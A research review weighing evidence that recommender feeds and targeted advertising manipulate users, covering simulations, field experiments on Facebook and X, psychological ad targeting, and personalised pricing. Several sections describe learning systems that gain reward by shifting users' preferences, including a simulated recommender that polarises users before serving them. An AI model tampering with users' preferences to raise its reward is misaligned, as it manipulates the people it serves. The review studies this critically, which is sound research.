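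Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommendation strategies can heavily manipulate real users. This goes too far, because no real person took part in the study. The 2022 version of the paper also states that a high click rate "does not mean" a better understanding of users' initial preferences. The published version, *Understanding or Manipulation* (2024), changes this to "does not necessarily mean", which fits the results better.

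More fundamentally, the test defines a favourite by how likely the user is to click on it. Showing an item on its own removes the influence of the items around it, but the user may still click on impulse. The test would count someone as manipulated if they discovered anime through the Chinese campaign and loved it, but not if they had always clicked on celebrity gossip and always regretted it.

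## Whether recommender systems change what people want

Surveys and time limits compare what people do with what they say they want. Both become less reliable if preference shifting occurs, meaning that a feed changes what people want instead of serving the wants they already have. Someone might then sincerely endorse a habit that the feed created.

### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gives the best-known version of this worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage at length. Russell says that the real way for software to maximise the chance of a click is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", though most people would expect it to look for items that the user likes. He adds that people with extreme political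 views tend to click more predictably, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

Predictability helps the software only if it leads to more clicks. Suppose someone clicks on half of the left-wing articles they see and half of the right-wing ones. The software gets about 50 clicks per 100 articles, whichever it shows. If the person later clicks on 90% of one side's articles and 10% of the other's, the software can get about 90 by showing only articles from the first side.

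The forum post says that a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this but expresses doubt that it was already happening. Changing people is hard, so noise or the gains from finding things people already like could easily swamp any gain from it. The post also distinguishes changing people's preferences from giving them information. Someone who already likes woodwork will watch more woodwork videos after discovering a channel that makes them, but their preferences haven't changed.

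### Why the horizon matters

A ranker that scores each post by the user's likely reaction to that post gives no credit for changing the user, because any benefit would come later. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, trains software by trial and error to choose actions that raise its total reward over many steps. The user's future state affects that total, so changing the user can increase it.

Suppose a user initially has a 50% chance of clicking on a cookery video and a 30% chance of clicking on one about a celebrity feud. Cookery videos don't change the user's tastes, but a video about the feud makes the user want more and raises the chance of a click on the next one to 80%.

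| Video shown on Monday | Chance of a click on Monday | Best available chance on Tuesday | Expected clicks over two days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Feud | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |

A one-step ranker shows cookery on both days. Software that maximises the two-day total shows the feud, giving up 0.2 clicks on Monday to gain 0.3 on Tuesday. Designers usually make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. The feud wins if

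0.3 + 0.8γ > 0.5 + 0.5γ

which is true when γ is above two-thirds. If the appetite lasts, a longer horizon makes the feud more attractive. Over ten days without discounting, it brings in 7.5 clicks and cookery brings in 5.

The software can learn this without any concept of taste if its records include some users who happened to see the feud early and clicked more afterwards, and if its reward includes the later clicks.

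A one-step ranker can also change people's tastes, but only as a side effect. If the feud had started with a 51% chance of a click, the ranker would have shown it and created the same appetite. But it would never show an item less likely to be clicked now in order to change what the user wants later.

The arithmetic also does not show that the change is bad, because the same numbers could describe someone who is bored by their first opera and loves the later ones.

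### Simulations of users who can change

Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups used simulations to test whether learning software would find this strategy. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that rewarding the software only for immediate results can fail as a safeguard. In the paper's experiment, a program played a simple game against its own previous move. Cooperating lowered its score by 0.5 points in the current round and raised it by 1 point in the next. A program that maximises only its score in the current round should never cooperate, and programs trained in the ordinary way almost never did.

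The researchers then trained many copies at once, and at intervals replaced the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. When the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate, even though the reward for each round had not changed. A program that cooperates in one round probably cooperated in the previous round too, so its score already includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. Selecting the best scores therefore favoured programs whose earlier choices had raised their later rewards.

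Platforms do something similar when they choose between ranking models. If a company runs two models for a month and keeps the one with higher engagement, it may be choosing the one that changed its users more, even if both models optimise only for the next click. Krueger and colleagues add that the problem can arise wherever software learns from human feedback, which would include language models trained on users' ratings.

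Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site. Showing an article always increased the reader's interest in similar articles, and readers returned more or less often depending on how much the top article interested them. Selection among 20 copies of the software made its predictions more accurate, and readers' interests changed faster and further. But the researchers stress that some of this drift was built in "by construction", so the experiment shows only that selection can increase it. They tried to prevent the increase by rotating the copies among different groups of users, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple game but not on the news site.

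*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) precisely defines the behaviour that Russell fears. A system exploits "user tampering" if it makes a recommendation that it would not have learned to make in a world where recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. In the example above, the long-horizon software tampers when it shows the feud on Monday. A one-step ranker that shows the feud because it has a 51% chance of a click is not tampering, since it would have made the same choice in that world too.

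In one simulation, a system recommended 30 political articles in a row to one of five kinds of user, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on either of the other kinds. Seeing an article from the opposing side raised users' chance of clicking on one from their own side, up to a maximum of 75%.

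With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their preferences. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on much more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It didn't try to change the centrist, because the simulation gave it no way to.

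Kasirzadeh and Evans based the polarising effect on research into how people respond to opposing views, but greatly simplified it. Their learning method is also guaranteed to approach the best strategy with enough practice, unlike the methods used on large platforms. The result therefore shows that tampering can be the best strategy for such a system, but not whether a real system would learn it.

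A much cruder program chose sources at random for ten articles, then used only the source with the most clicks, and it got a similar number of clicks overall. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because their system kept learning to tamper even though a safer strategy would have done about as well. It also means that a company in this simulated world could forbid tampering and lose few clicks.

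*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to detect such changes before a system goes live. It trains a model on past records to predict how users' tastes would develop under a new recommender. It then compares these predictions with "natural" shifts, which it approximates by predicting how tastes would develop if the system recommended items at random. The difference is measured by how much more a person values the items they chose than they would have if their tastes had developed naturally. If they value the items at 8 but would otherwise have valued them at 5, the difference is 3.

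In one simulation, a recommender trained by reinforcement learning pushed users with varied tastes towards the same taste. A one-step recommender did the same, but less strongly. On a score that penalised unnatural shifts, the reinforcement learner did 35% worse than the one-step recommender, which did 40% worse than a system trained to avoid such shifts. These percentages depend on the simulated users, whose tastes changed according to a formula from earlier research. The penalty is also deliberately cautious, and would lower the score of a system that introduced someone to jazz, even if that person was delighted.

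### Whether real platforms meet the conditions

Some real systems do have long horizons. Carroll and colleagues describe how YouTube, Meta and others significantly improved their recommenders with reinforcement learning. Facebook has also tried using it to decide when to send notifications. But, as a reply to the forum post points out, Facebook's paper leaves it unclear whether a method that didn't look ahead would have worked just as well. Even without reinforcement learning, companies can reward long-term effects by tuning a ranking formula to keep users coming back, as Google and LinkedIn have done.

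Even with a long horizon, software will learn to change people's tastes only if its recommendations shift them enough for it to detect, and if shifting them raises the measure it optimises more than serving existing tastes would. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of undesirable and manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". The simulations could not measure it, because in each one the researchers decided how easily users' tastes would change.

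People may also resist these changes. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models users who click less when they notice their opinions drifting too far. Each user's opinion is a weighted average of their innate view, their previous view, the item they have just seen and their friends' views. Suppose we leave out the friends and give the other three weights of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. If the innate view is 0 and the platform keeps recommending content at 1, someone who always clicks ends up at 0.375. Someone who dislikes drifting that far clicks less and less, and moves back towards 0.

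This is a reasonable objection to models in which users passively absorb everything. But it assumes that people have an innate view they keep returning to, which rules out permanent change from the start. It also assumes that they notice the drift, which they are least likely to do when it is slow.

### Experiments on real feeds

In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) switched a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one during the 2020 American election. The users spent substantially less time on both platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content, and on Facebook they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends. Over three months, however, the switch did not significantly change how polarised their views on political issues were, their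 hostility towards the other party or their political knowledge. According to *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), other experiments on Meta's platforms that reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources also left political attitudes unchanged.

These results are evidence that people's opinions don't depend on continued exposure to a ranked feed. They are weaker evidence about whether ranked feeds helped form those opinions, because participants had already been using the platforms, and three months without ranking might not undo the effects of several years with it.

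*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that tested both switching to X's ranked feed and switching away from it. Active American users were paid to keep to either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in summer 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the ranked feed was a change for them. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

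| Outcome | Switching ranking on | Switching ranking off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Party loyalty and hostility between parties | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Only the first two effects of switching ranking on are statistically significant. If views followed a bell curve, a shift of 0.12 would move a user from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Among users who switched to the ranked feed, 41% had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the Ukrainian president, compared with 33% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

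Gauthier and colleagues attribute the different effects of switching ranking on and off to the accounts people followed. The ranked feed showed more posts by conservative political activists than the chronological feed did, and users who switched to it became more likely to follow such accounts. Afterwards, even their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of users who had never switched. People who turned ranking off kept following the same accounts as before. This may be why Guess and colleagues found no change in attitudes on Facebook and Instagram.

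But users who had chosen the chronological feed may have differed from the rest in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The effects on opinion also seem to come mainly from Republicans and independents. The experiment shows that a ranked feed can influence opinions and have a lasting effect on whom people follow, but not that X's software had learned to change people to keep them engaged. A one-step ranker that favoured popular posts could have had the same effect. Some users may have discovered accounts that suited views they already held, as the woodworker discovered a channel.

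Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested whether recommendations changed people's opinions over a single session. They built a site resembling YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants. In three of the experiments, people watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each following video from four recommendations, watching up to five in total. One version of the site recommended three videos that agreed with the last one and one that didn't, while the other recommended two of each. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

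The one-sided recommendations raised the liberal share of the videos liberals chose by 6 percentage points and lowered the liberal share of the videos conservatives chose by 12. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in the videos on offer is enough to explain the result without any change in what people wanted.

Participants' opinions hardly changed. Most of the effects were statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the largest significant one was 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The method could detect persuasion, because moderates' opinions did depend on whether their first video was liberal or conservative. In the fourth experiment, some participants watched increasingly extreme videos, which also had little effect on their opinions. Liu and colleagues conclude that the evidence doesn't fit the popular claim that YouTube radicalises its users en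 masse, but they can't rule out effects that take years or occur only in a small, vulnerable group.

### What these experiments could miss

A slow change can be too small to detect in a short trial. The X experiment's estimate for political views has a margin of error of roughly 0.09 standard deviations. A feed that shifted people's views by 0.01 standard deviations a week would move them by 0.07 in seven weeks, which the experiment could easily have missed. At that rate, the shift would reach about 0.5 after a year.

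The effects found in trials that alter people's feeds might not continue. The longest of these trials, by Stray and colleagues, used a browser extension to rearrange the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for up to six months around the 2024 election. Its five alternative rankings added or promoted material such as constructive posts and reliable news. On average, they narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers filtered antidemocratic and hostile posts from the X feeds of 1,256 Americans. Stray and colleagues report that this narrowed the gap by 2.1 degrees in only ten days.

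The two experiments changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that such effects keep growing month after month. The longer trial was also limited because the extension didn't work on phone apps and the last survey received only 3,739 responses.

Its results for time spent also fit poorly with Russell's suggestion that extreme users are easier to engage. The alternative rankings, designed to reduce hostility, cut use by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but raised it by 0.32 on X.

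All of these trials also miss any effect of ranking on what people post. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out this limitation in the work by Guess and colleagues.

Politics is also a poor place to look for the effects that matter most to the steering claim. Party loyalty is hard to change by any means. According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, political identities may take much longer than several weeks to change, while opinions on current issues may change more quickly. Platforms earn money when people want to check their phones again or watch another similar video, not from party loyalty itself. A feed could make someone too impatient to sit through a film without changing any of their political opinions.

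The experiment by Allcott and colleagues offers better evidence about appetites, because the people they paid to cut back went on using the apps less after the payments stopped. A system that counts future use in its reward could benefit from building habits, though the experiment doesn't show that any system has learned to do so. In the Chinese experiment with bedtime reminders, the extra night-time use also lasted for weeks, but either new tastes or better recommendations would produce that pattern.

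To test whether a long-horizon ranker changes users' tastes or only makes better recommendations, a platform could randomly assign new users to either a long-horizon or a one-step ranker for a year, then offer everyone the same unranked selection of videos. Better recommendations alone would leave both groups wanting much the same things, so if the long-horizon group had come to prefer whatever kept people watching, the ranker would have changed their tastes.

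## Whether personal data adds power to sell

A platform can profit from personal data without changing anyone's tastes. It can use the data for matching, which means finding people who already want a product, like Doctorow's fridge buyers. A seller can also use data to estimate how much each person would pay and set the price accordingly. Or the data may reveal when a person is easiest to tempt and which words will tempt them, as Calo fears. All three uses bring in money, but only the last works on impulses, so proof that personal data are profitable doesn't prove steering.

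### Advertisements matched to personality

*Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known test of whether data can help advertisers choose the right words for each person. The researchers ran three advertising campaigns that reached about 3.7 million people on Facebook and its partner services. Facebook let advertisers select people by the pages they had liked, but not by personality. The researchers had a database of users who had taken a personality questionnaire and shared their likes, so they knew which pages went with which traits. Fans of the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, and people who liked a page called "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

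The first campaign sold beauty products to British women. The researchers wrote some advertisements for extraverts and others for introverts, and showed both sets to both audiences. The second used the same design for a crossword app, but with openness to experience, which is how much people prefer novelty to convention. The third promoted a puzzle game to players of similar games, who were unusually introverted. The researchers compared the company's usual message, which began "Ready? FIRE!", with a gentler one that began "Phew! Hard day?"

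These are the results, recalculated per 10,000 people reached:

| Product | Bought or installed, matched advertisement | Bought or installed, other advertisement | Relative gain | Extra people per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty products | 1.5 | 1.0 | 54% | 0.5 |
| Crossword app | 66 | 51 | 30% | 15 |
| Puzzle game | 37 | 32 | 15% | 5 |

The campaign with the largest relative gain had the smallest effect on the people who saw it. If a better advertisement raises the share of viewers who buy from 0.10% to 0.15%, sales rise by 50%, but only 5 more people in 10,000 buy. In the beauty campaign, matching produced about one extra purchase for every 19,000 women reached.

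Even so, the retailer made more profit from matched advertisements than from mismatched ones. Judging by the costs per purchase that Matz and colleagues report, it spent about £1,900 on each type. The matched advertisements brought in 238 purchases and a profit of roughly £7,900, while the mismatched ones brought in 152 purchases and roughly £5,000.

Small effects could also add up, because people see many advertisements. If someone saw 50 a day and matching always added as much as it did for the beauty retailer, they would make about one extra purchase a year. This estimate is generous, because a purchase prompted by one advertisement may replace another purchase, and many women in the campaign probably saw its advertisements more than once, so the effect per viewing would be smaller. The total could be larger for products that people take up more readily, such as free apps.

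### Who saw which advertisement

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity* that the campaigns were not proper experiments. Matz and colleagues chose the audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software chose which members of that audience saw it, looking for people likely to respond. The introverts who saw one advertisement may therefore have differed from the introverts who saw the other.

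Suppose, for illustration, that 0.3% of keen shoppers will buy a product after seeing either of two advertisements for it, and 0.1% of other people will. The software happens to show the first advertisement to a group in which 70% are keen shoppers and the second to a group in which 30% are. The first will sell to 0.24% of its viewers and the second to 0.16%, so the first will appear 50% better even though the two work equally well.

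This doubt applies to the crossword results. In the audience with low openness, 18,210 people saw the advertisement written for them and only 8,926 saw the other. The researchers spent more on the first, which may explain the imbalance, but the two groups were not equal halves of one audience. Nearly all the benefit of matching came from the low-openness audience. People high in openness installed the app slightly less often after seeing the advertisement meant for them, though the difference could be chance.

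The evidence from the beauty campaign is stronger. Its four groups were of similar size, and matched advertisements did better with both extraverts and introverts. If the software had simply found keener shoppers for one set of advertisements, that set would have done better with both audiences, but neither did. The software would have had to find keener shoppers for whichever advertisement matched, which Matz and colleagues called highly unlikely in their published reply. Matched and unmatched advertisements also drew the same clicks, which is slight evidence that the matched ones didn't go to more responsive people. But the software is designed to find different people for different advertisements, and without random assignment nobody can tell how much of the 54% came from the wording.

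The problem persisted after the debate over this study. Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, explain that the tool platforms offer advertisers as an A/B test still shows each advertisement to a different, "undetectably optimized" mix of users, so the comparison combines the effect of the advertisement with the effect of the targeting. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* (2025), a review of academic work that used these tools, reports that researchers show little awareness of this problem and that their habits have hardly changed over time.

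Platforms also offer a more reliable test, the lift test, which withholds an advertisement from a random group of the people eligible to see it. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, find that Meta's lift tests give valid results and that advertisers can reduce the problem in its A/B tests. A lift test can show whether a campaign worked, but not whether that was because of its wording or because it reached the right people.

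Later researchers mostly avoided the difficulty by working outside the platforms, in surveys and laboratories where they could decide who saw what. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025), in *How persuasive is personalized advertising?*, combined 53 experiments and found that personalised advertisements were generally better than generic ones at changing attitudes and intentions. People found the personalised ones more relevant, and this explained the advantage. The result is consistent with personalisation working mainly by matching people to things that interest them, although an advertisement that plays on a vulnerability could also seem relevant.

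Matz and others have since tried the idea with advertisements written by AI. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* reports a test in which participants saw iPhone advertisements aimed at different personalities. When the advertisement appealed to extraverts, participants who were one standard deviation more extraverted said they would pay $33 more for the phone. The figure for openness was $19, which could have been chance. Participants weren't spending their own money, so the $33 measures a message's appeal more than its power to sell. The test also used advertisements that people read, not conversations with a chatbot.

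Warning people that they are being targeted doesn't seem to protect them much. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* reports experiments on political advertisements matched to readers' openness. Participants rated the matched advertisements as more persuasive, and warnings made no meaningful difference. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, users who realise what the platform knows can refuse to be influenced, but this result suggests that real people may find it harder to refuse than the model assumes. However, people can rate an advertisement as persuasive without being persuaded by it.

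### What targeting is worth to advertisers

Hwang argued that much online advertising may not affect sales at all. Testing this claim requires knowing how many customers would have bought anyway, because advertisers target people who are already likely to buy. Comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who didn't therefore makes the advertisement look more effective than it is, and statistical corrections don't fully solve the problem. In 15 American experiments at Facebook, such methods overstated the effects of advertising, according to the Marketing Science Institute's summary *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement*. In half of the experiments, the estimated increase in purchases was wrong by a factor of three.

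Better evidence comes from a much larger set of lift tests. *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* (Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues, 2024) covers more than 70,000 advertisers on Facebook and Instagram. It estimates what Meta's advertising would be worth without off-site data, meaning records of what people do on other companies' websites and apps. For example, when someone buys a pair of shoes from an online shop, the shop informs Facebook, whose software then shows the shoes to people it classes as similar to the buyer (Becker Friedman Institute, *Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers on Meta*).

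*Estimating the Value of Offsite Data to Advertisers* (2023), an earlier presentation of the research, describes the method. The researchers took live campaigns that used off-site data to find likely buyers, and withheld each advertisement from a random group of users, who saw the runner-up in the auction instead. For a small share of users, they also changed the campaign's goal to finding people likely to click, and again withheld the advertisement from some of them at random. Facebook can observe clicks without data from other websites. The advertisers came from 161 countries, and 94% of those notified in advance let the experiment go ahead.

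With off-site data, the median cost of gaining a customer who would not otherwise have bought was $38.16. Without it, the median loss in effectiveness would raise this cost by 31%, to $49.93, so $1,000 would buy about 20 extra customers instead of 26. Smaller advertisers lost disproportionately more.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that online advertisements hardly work. But whether $38 is a good price depends on what a customer is worth, and results varied widely. In the 2023 version, a tenth of advertisers gained fewer than five extra customers for each $1,000 they spent, while another tenth gained about 190 or more. Hwang could be right about many advertisers in the first group.

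The 31% measures how much advertisers gain when a system can learn who buys and not just who clicks, not the value of all personal data. The experiment changed what the software predicted but not the data it had about each user, so Meta could still use a person's age, interests and past behaviour to predict who would click. Removing personal data altogether might cause a larger loss.

Each further kind of data may be worth less than the one before. *The Economic Value of User Tracking for Publishers* examined what tracking is worth to websites that sell advertising space. Recognising a user through an identifying code was worth the most, while adding their browsing history, which most people find intrusive, was worth little. If the same holds elsewhere, the commercial pressure to collect ever more data, which Zuboff describes, may weaken fairly early.

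Wernerfelt and colleagues also found that, six months after the experiment, advertisements that used off-site data had produced more long-term customers per dollar than those that did not. They call this suggestive evidence about whether advertisements help or hurt people, reasoning that a dissatisfied customer would not return. This is somewhat reassuring, but people also return to things they wish they could give up.

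In the 2023 version, losing off-site data raised the cost of gaining a long-term customer by 16%, and of gaining any extra customer by about 35%. If the two figures are comparable, the data are more useful for finding people who will buy once than people who will keep buying. Some of those single purchases may have been impulses, but others were probably planned, such as buying a sofa. The researchers warn that they cannot judge the overall effect on society, partly because they didn't measure how much people value their privacy.

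### What buyers get

The advertising industry says that targeting saves people time and money by showing them products they want. Schnadower Mustri, Adjerid and Acquisti (2022), in *Behavioral advertising and consumer welfare*, tested this by comparing the products in people's own advertisements with products they could have found elsewhere. They asked 487 participants to browse randomly chosen websites on their own computers and send in links from the advertisements they saw there. The researchers searched online for a competitor to each advertised product. A few days later, participants rated the advertised products, the competing ones and some random ones without knowing in advance which was which.

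Participants were more inclined to buy the advertised products than the random ones, because the advertised products were more relevant to them. But they were just as interested in products from search results, and on average they didn't find the advertised products very relevant. The advertised products also tended to come from lower-quality sellers. When an advertisement and a search result offered the same product, the advertisement was more likely to have the higher price.

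These results surprised the researchers, so a year later they ran a second study with 490 participants, described in *Behavioral Advertising and Consumer Welfare* (2024). Advertised products again cost more and came from worse sellers. They were more relevant than random products, but this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for participants' earlier searches. Much of the apparent matching may therefore come from showing people things they were already looking for.

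To explain the prices, Schnadower Mustri and colleagues use a 1980 model by the economist Hal Varian, in which some customers compare prices and others don't. A shop with high prices can survive on the customers who don't compare. An advertisement that follows someone around the web may be a good way to reach these customers, because it lets them buy without searching. The researchers offer this explanation only as a conjecture, made after seeing the results.

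Behavioural advertising, which selects people by their past browsing, gives smaller sellers a way to reach customers when large sellers dominate search results. This fits Wernerfelt and colleagues' finding that smaller advertisers depend more on off-site data. Buyers may still get a poor deal from advertising that helps small sellers.

Neither study included untargeted advertisements for real products that companies had chosen to promote. Advertised products may cost more than products in search results because somebody has to pay for the advertising, whether or not it uses personal data. The researchers also caution that their results, which come from display advertisements on websites, may not apply to social media, Amazon or phones. The results still give reason to doubt that an advertisement helps the person who sees it just because it is relevant.

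Advertising might benefit people indirectly by paying for things they use for free. *Economic Rationales for Regulating Behavioral Ads*, by Moradi, Cheyre and Acquisti, describes the industry's position that restrictions would hurt consumers along with everyone else. The evidence is mixed. Schnadower Mustri and colleagues cite research that found no significant effect of the EU's privacy law on the content of European news sites, and only a small and temporary effect of Apple's tracking limits on apps, but they acknowledge contrary evidence from other studies.

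Facebook has shown no advertisements to a random 0.5% of its users since 2013, to test whether advertisements make its service worse. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) compared these people with ordinary users. Several of the researchers worked at Meta. They offered 53,166 participants real choices between money and access to Facebook, much as Aral and colleagues did. The median user needed $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the two groups did not differ significantly. The sample was large enough to detect a difference of $3.18, so advertisements apparently reduce the service's value to the median user by less than a tenth. Either people barely mind the advertisements, or the useful ones make up for the annoying ones.

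This counts against the view that advertisements make Facebook miserable to use, but it is much weaker evidence about purchases. Someone who regrets buying a gadget they saw on Facebook may blame the gadget, or themselves, and still want the same $32 to give up the site for a month. Even if people noticed that they were losing $2 a month to such purchases, the effect would be too small to detect. The ad-free users saw no advertisements at all, so the comparison can't separate personalised advertisements from generic ones. Both groups also had the same feed, ranked in the same way, so whatever makes people scroll for longer than they intended affected both.

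### A different price for each person

Personal data can also help a seller charge more to customers who would pay more. Suppose a product costs nothing to make and has three potential customers. If the seller must charge everyone the same, the most profitable price is $7, which brings in $14. The table shows what happens if the seller can guess roughly what each person would pay. A customer's gain is the most they would pay minus the price.

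| Customer | Most they would pay | Gain when the price is $7 for everyone | Personal price | Gain at the personal price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | $10 | $3 | $9 | $1 |
| Ben | $7 | $0 | $6 | $1 |
| Carla | $4 | $0 (doesn't buy) | $3.50 | $0.50 |

The seller now takes $18.50. Two of the three customers are better off, and Carla can afford the product for the first time. But Ana loses more than the others gain, so the customers' total gain, or consumer surplus, falls from $3 to $2.50.

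In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare* (2023), Jean-Pierre Dubé and Sanjog Misra found the same pattern in a real business, the job-advertising website ZipRecruiter. The site normally charged small businesses $99 a month. They first offered new customers randomly chosen prices between $19 and $399 and recorded who signed up. With these results, they could use what a business had told the site about itself and the job to predict how it would respond to a price. They checked the predictions in a second experiment with new customers.

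By their estimates, moving from $99 to the best single price would raise profits by 55%, and personalised prices would raise them by a further 19%. With personalised prices, more than 60% of customers would pay less than the best single price, but total consumer surplus would fall by about 23%. Most of the extra profit would therefore not depend on personal data, because ZipRecruiter had been charging too little and a random test of prices was enough to discover this.

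The customers were companies deciding how much to spend on recruitment, which is very unlike an impulse purchase. Personalised pricing meant higher prices for those with the greatest need to hire or the largest budgets, and it didn't depend on catching them in a weak moment. The experiment shows that using data can be profitable, and can leave customers worse off as a group, without steering their impulses.

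Regulators have looked for similar practices in shops. In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published its first findings on what it calls surveillance pricing, based on documents from companies that supply pricing software and advice. These companies had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. According to the Commission's staff, their tools can draw on a person's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket. The staff gave the example of a shop that identifies someone as a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers on the first page of results. The shop personalises the ranking, much as a feed does, without changing any prices, and relies on the parent not to look at the second page.

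That example and the others were hypothetical, however, because the Commission had to keep the companies' information confidential. The findings show that the tools exist and that sellers pay for them, but not how many shops charge individuals different prices or how large the differences are.

One of the clearest recent cases of different shoppers seeing different prices apparently did not involve personal data. In December 2025 two American advocacy groups, Consumer Reports and the Groundwork Collaborative, published *Same Cart, Different Price*, for which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries at the same time on the delivery app Instacart. About three-quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest was as much as 23% above the lowest. Instacart said it assigned the prices at random and did not use personal data. It ended the tests later that month. Delta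 Air Lines, which uses AI to help set fares, likewise told American senators in 2025 that it did not use personal data to set individual prices.

If the companies' accounts are accurate, these prices are not personalised. But random tests still matter, as Dubé and Misra's work shows, because a seller that wants to personalise prices has to learn how different people respond to different prices, and the best way to do that is to vary prices at random. A company could use the results only to choose one good price for everyone, as ZipRecruiter could have done, or also to fit prices to individuals. Shoppers would have trouble telling which, since they see only their own price.

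### Where impulses come in

A price based on what someone would calmly pay takes their money without affecting their judgement. Personalised pricing would exploit impulses if the seller charged more because of a passing state of mind, as a game might by raising the price of an extra life just after a near miss. Dubé and Misra's results provide little evidence on whether this would work, because ZipRecruiter's data described businesses and jobs, which don't change from minute to minute.

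Of the advertising studies, the one on a puzzle game comes closest to testing whether reaching people at a weak moment helps to sell. The message "Phew! Hard day?" addresses tired people, whatever their personality, and it got more people to install the game than the standard message did. But Matz and colleagues chose it to suit introverts and ran it at all hours for a week, rather than timing it for when people were tired. They also didn't ask players whether they were glad to have the game, though some had probably had a hard day and enjoyed it.

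The work by Schnadower Mustri and colleagues also bears on impulses. If advertised products cost more than the same products in search results, someone who buys straight from an advertisement pays more than if they had looked around first. Their participants didn't buy anything, though, so nobody knows how many people would have looked around.

Wernerfelt and colleagues' results are the strongest evidence that personal data increase sales, but they are mainly evidence of matching, in which software finds people who are likely to buy. The software measured only purchases, so it would have counted a present for a friend and a regretted late-night purchase in the same way.

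Better matching can also harm the people it targets. Matz and colleagues warn that advertisers could use the same methods to show online casinos to people whose traits are associated with compulsive gambling. Such an advertisement would be highly relevant to the person who saw it and would probably sell well. If the gambler kept returning, a six-month follow-up would count this as customer loyalty.

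## Whether exploiting impulses pays in the long run

A compulsive gambler may bring a casino money for years, while someone who regrets a late-night purchase may never return to the shop. The claim that platforms steer users' impulses toward profit can hold as a general rule only if exploiting those impulses stays profitable after users have had time to react.

### A gain now and a loss later

Suppose a company that earns $100 a month finds a change that raises revenue per visit by 10% but drives away 1% of the remaining visits each month. After t months, its monthly revenue is

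110 × 0.99^t

The last column of the table shows a second possibility, in which the company loses visits at the same pace, but the losses stop at 5%.

| Time since the change | Monthly revenue if visits keep falling | Monthly revenue if the loss stops at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $109.40 | $109.40 |
| 5 months | $104.60 | $104.60 |
| 10 months | $99.50 | $104.50 |
| 24 months | $86.40 | $104.50 |

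If visits keep falling, monthly revenue drops below its old level after ten months, and after about 20 months the company has earned less in total than if it had changed nothing. If the loss stops at 5%, the change pays indefinitely, because the company stays ahead as long as it never loses more than 9.1% of its visits. A two-week test gives the same result whether visits keep falling or the loss stops at 5%.

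Most tests are about that short. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, who put the typical length between three days and three months. It also cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most tests ran for two weeks or less. Short tests include too many of a platform's most active users and can miss people who don't visit during the test.

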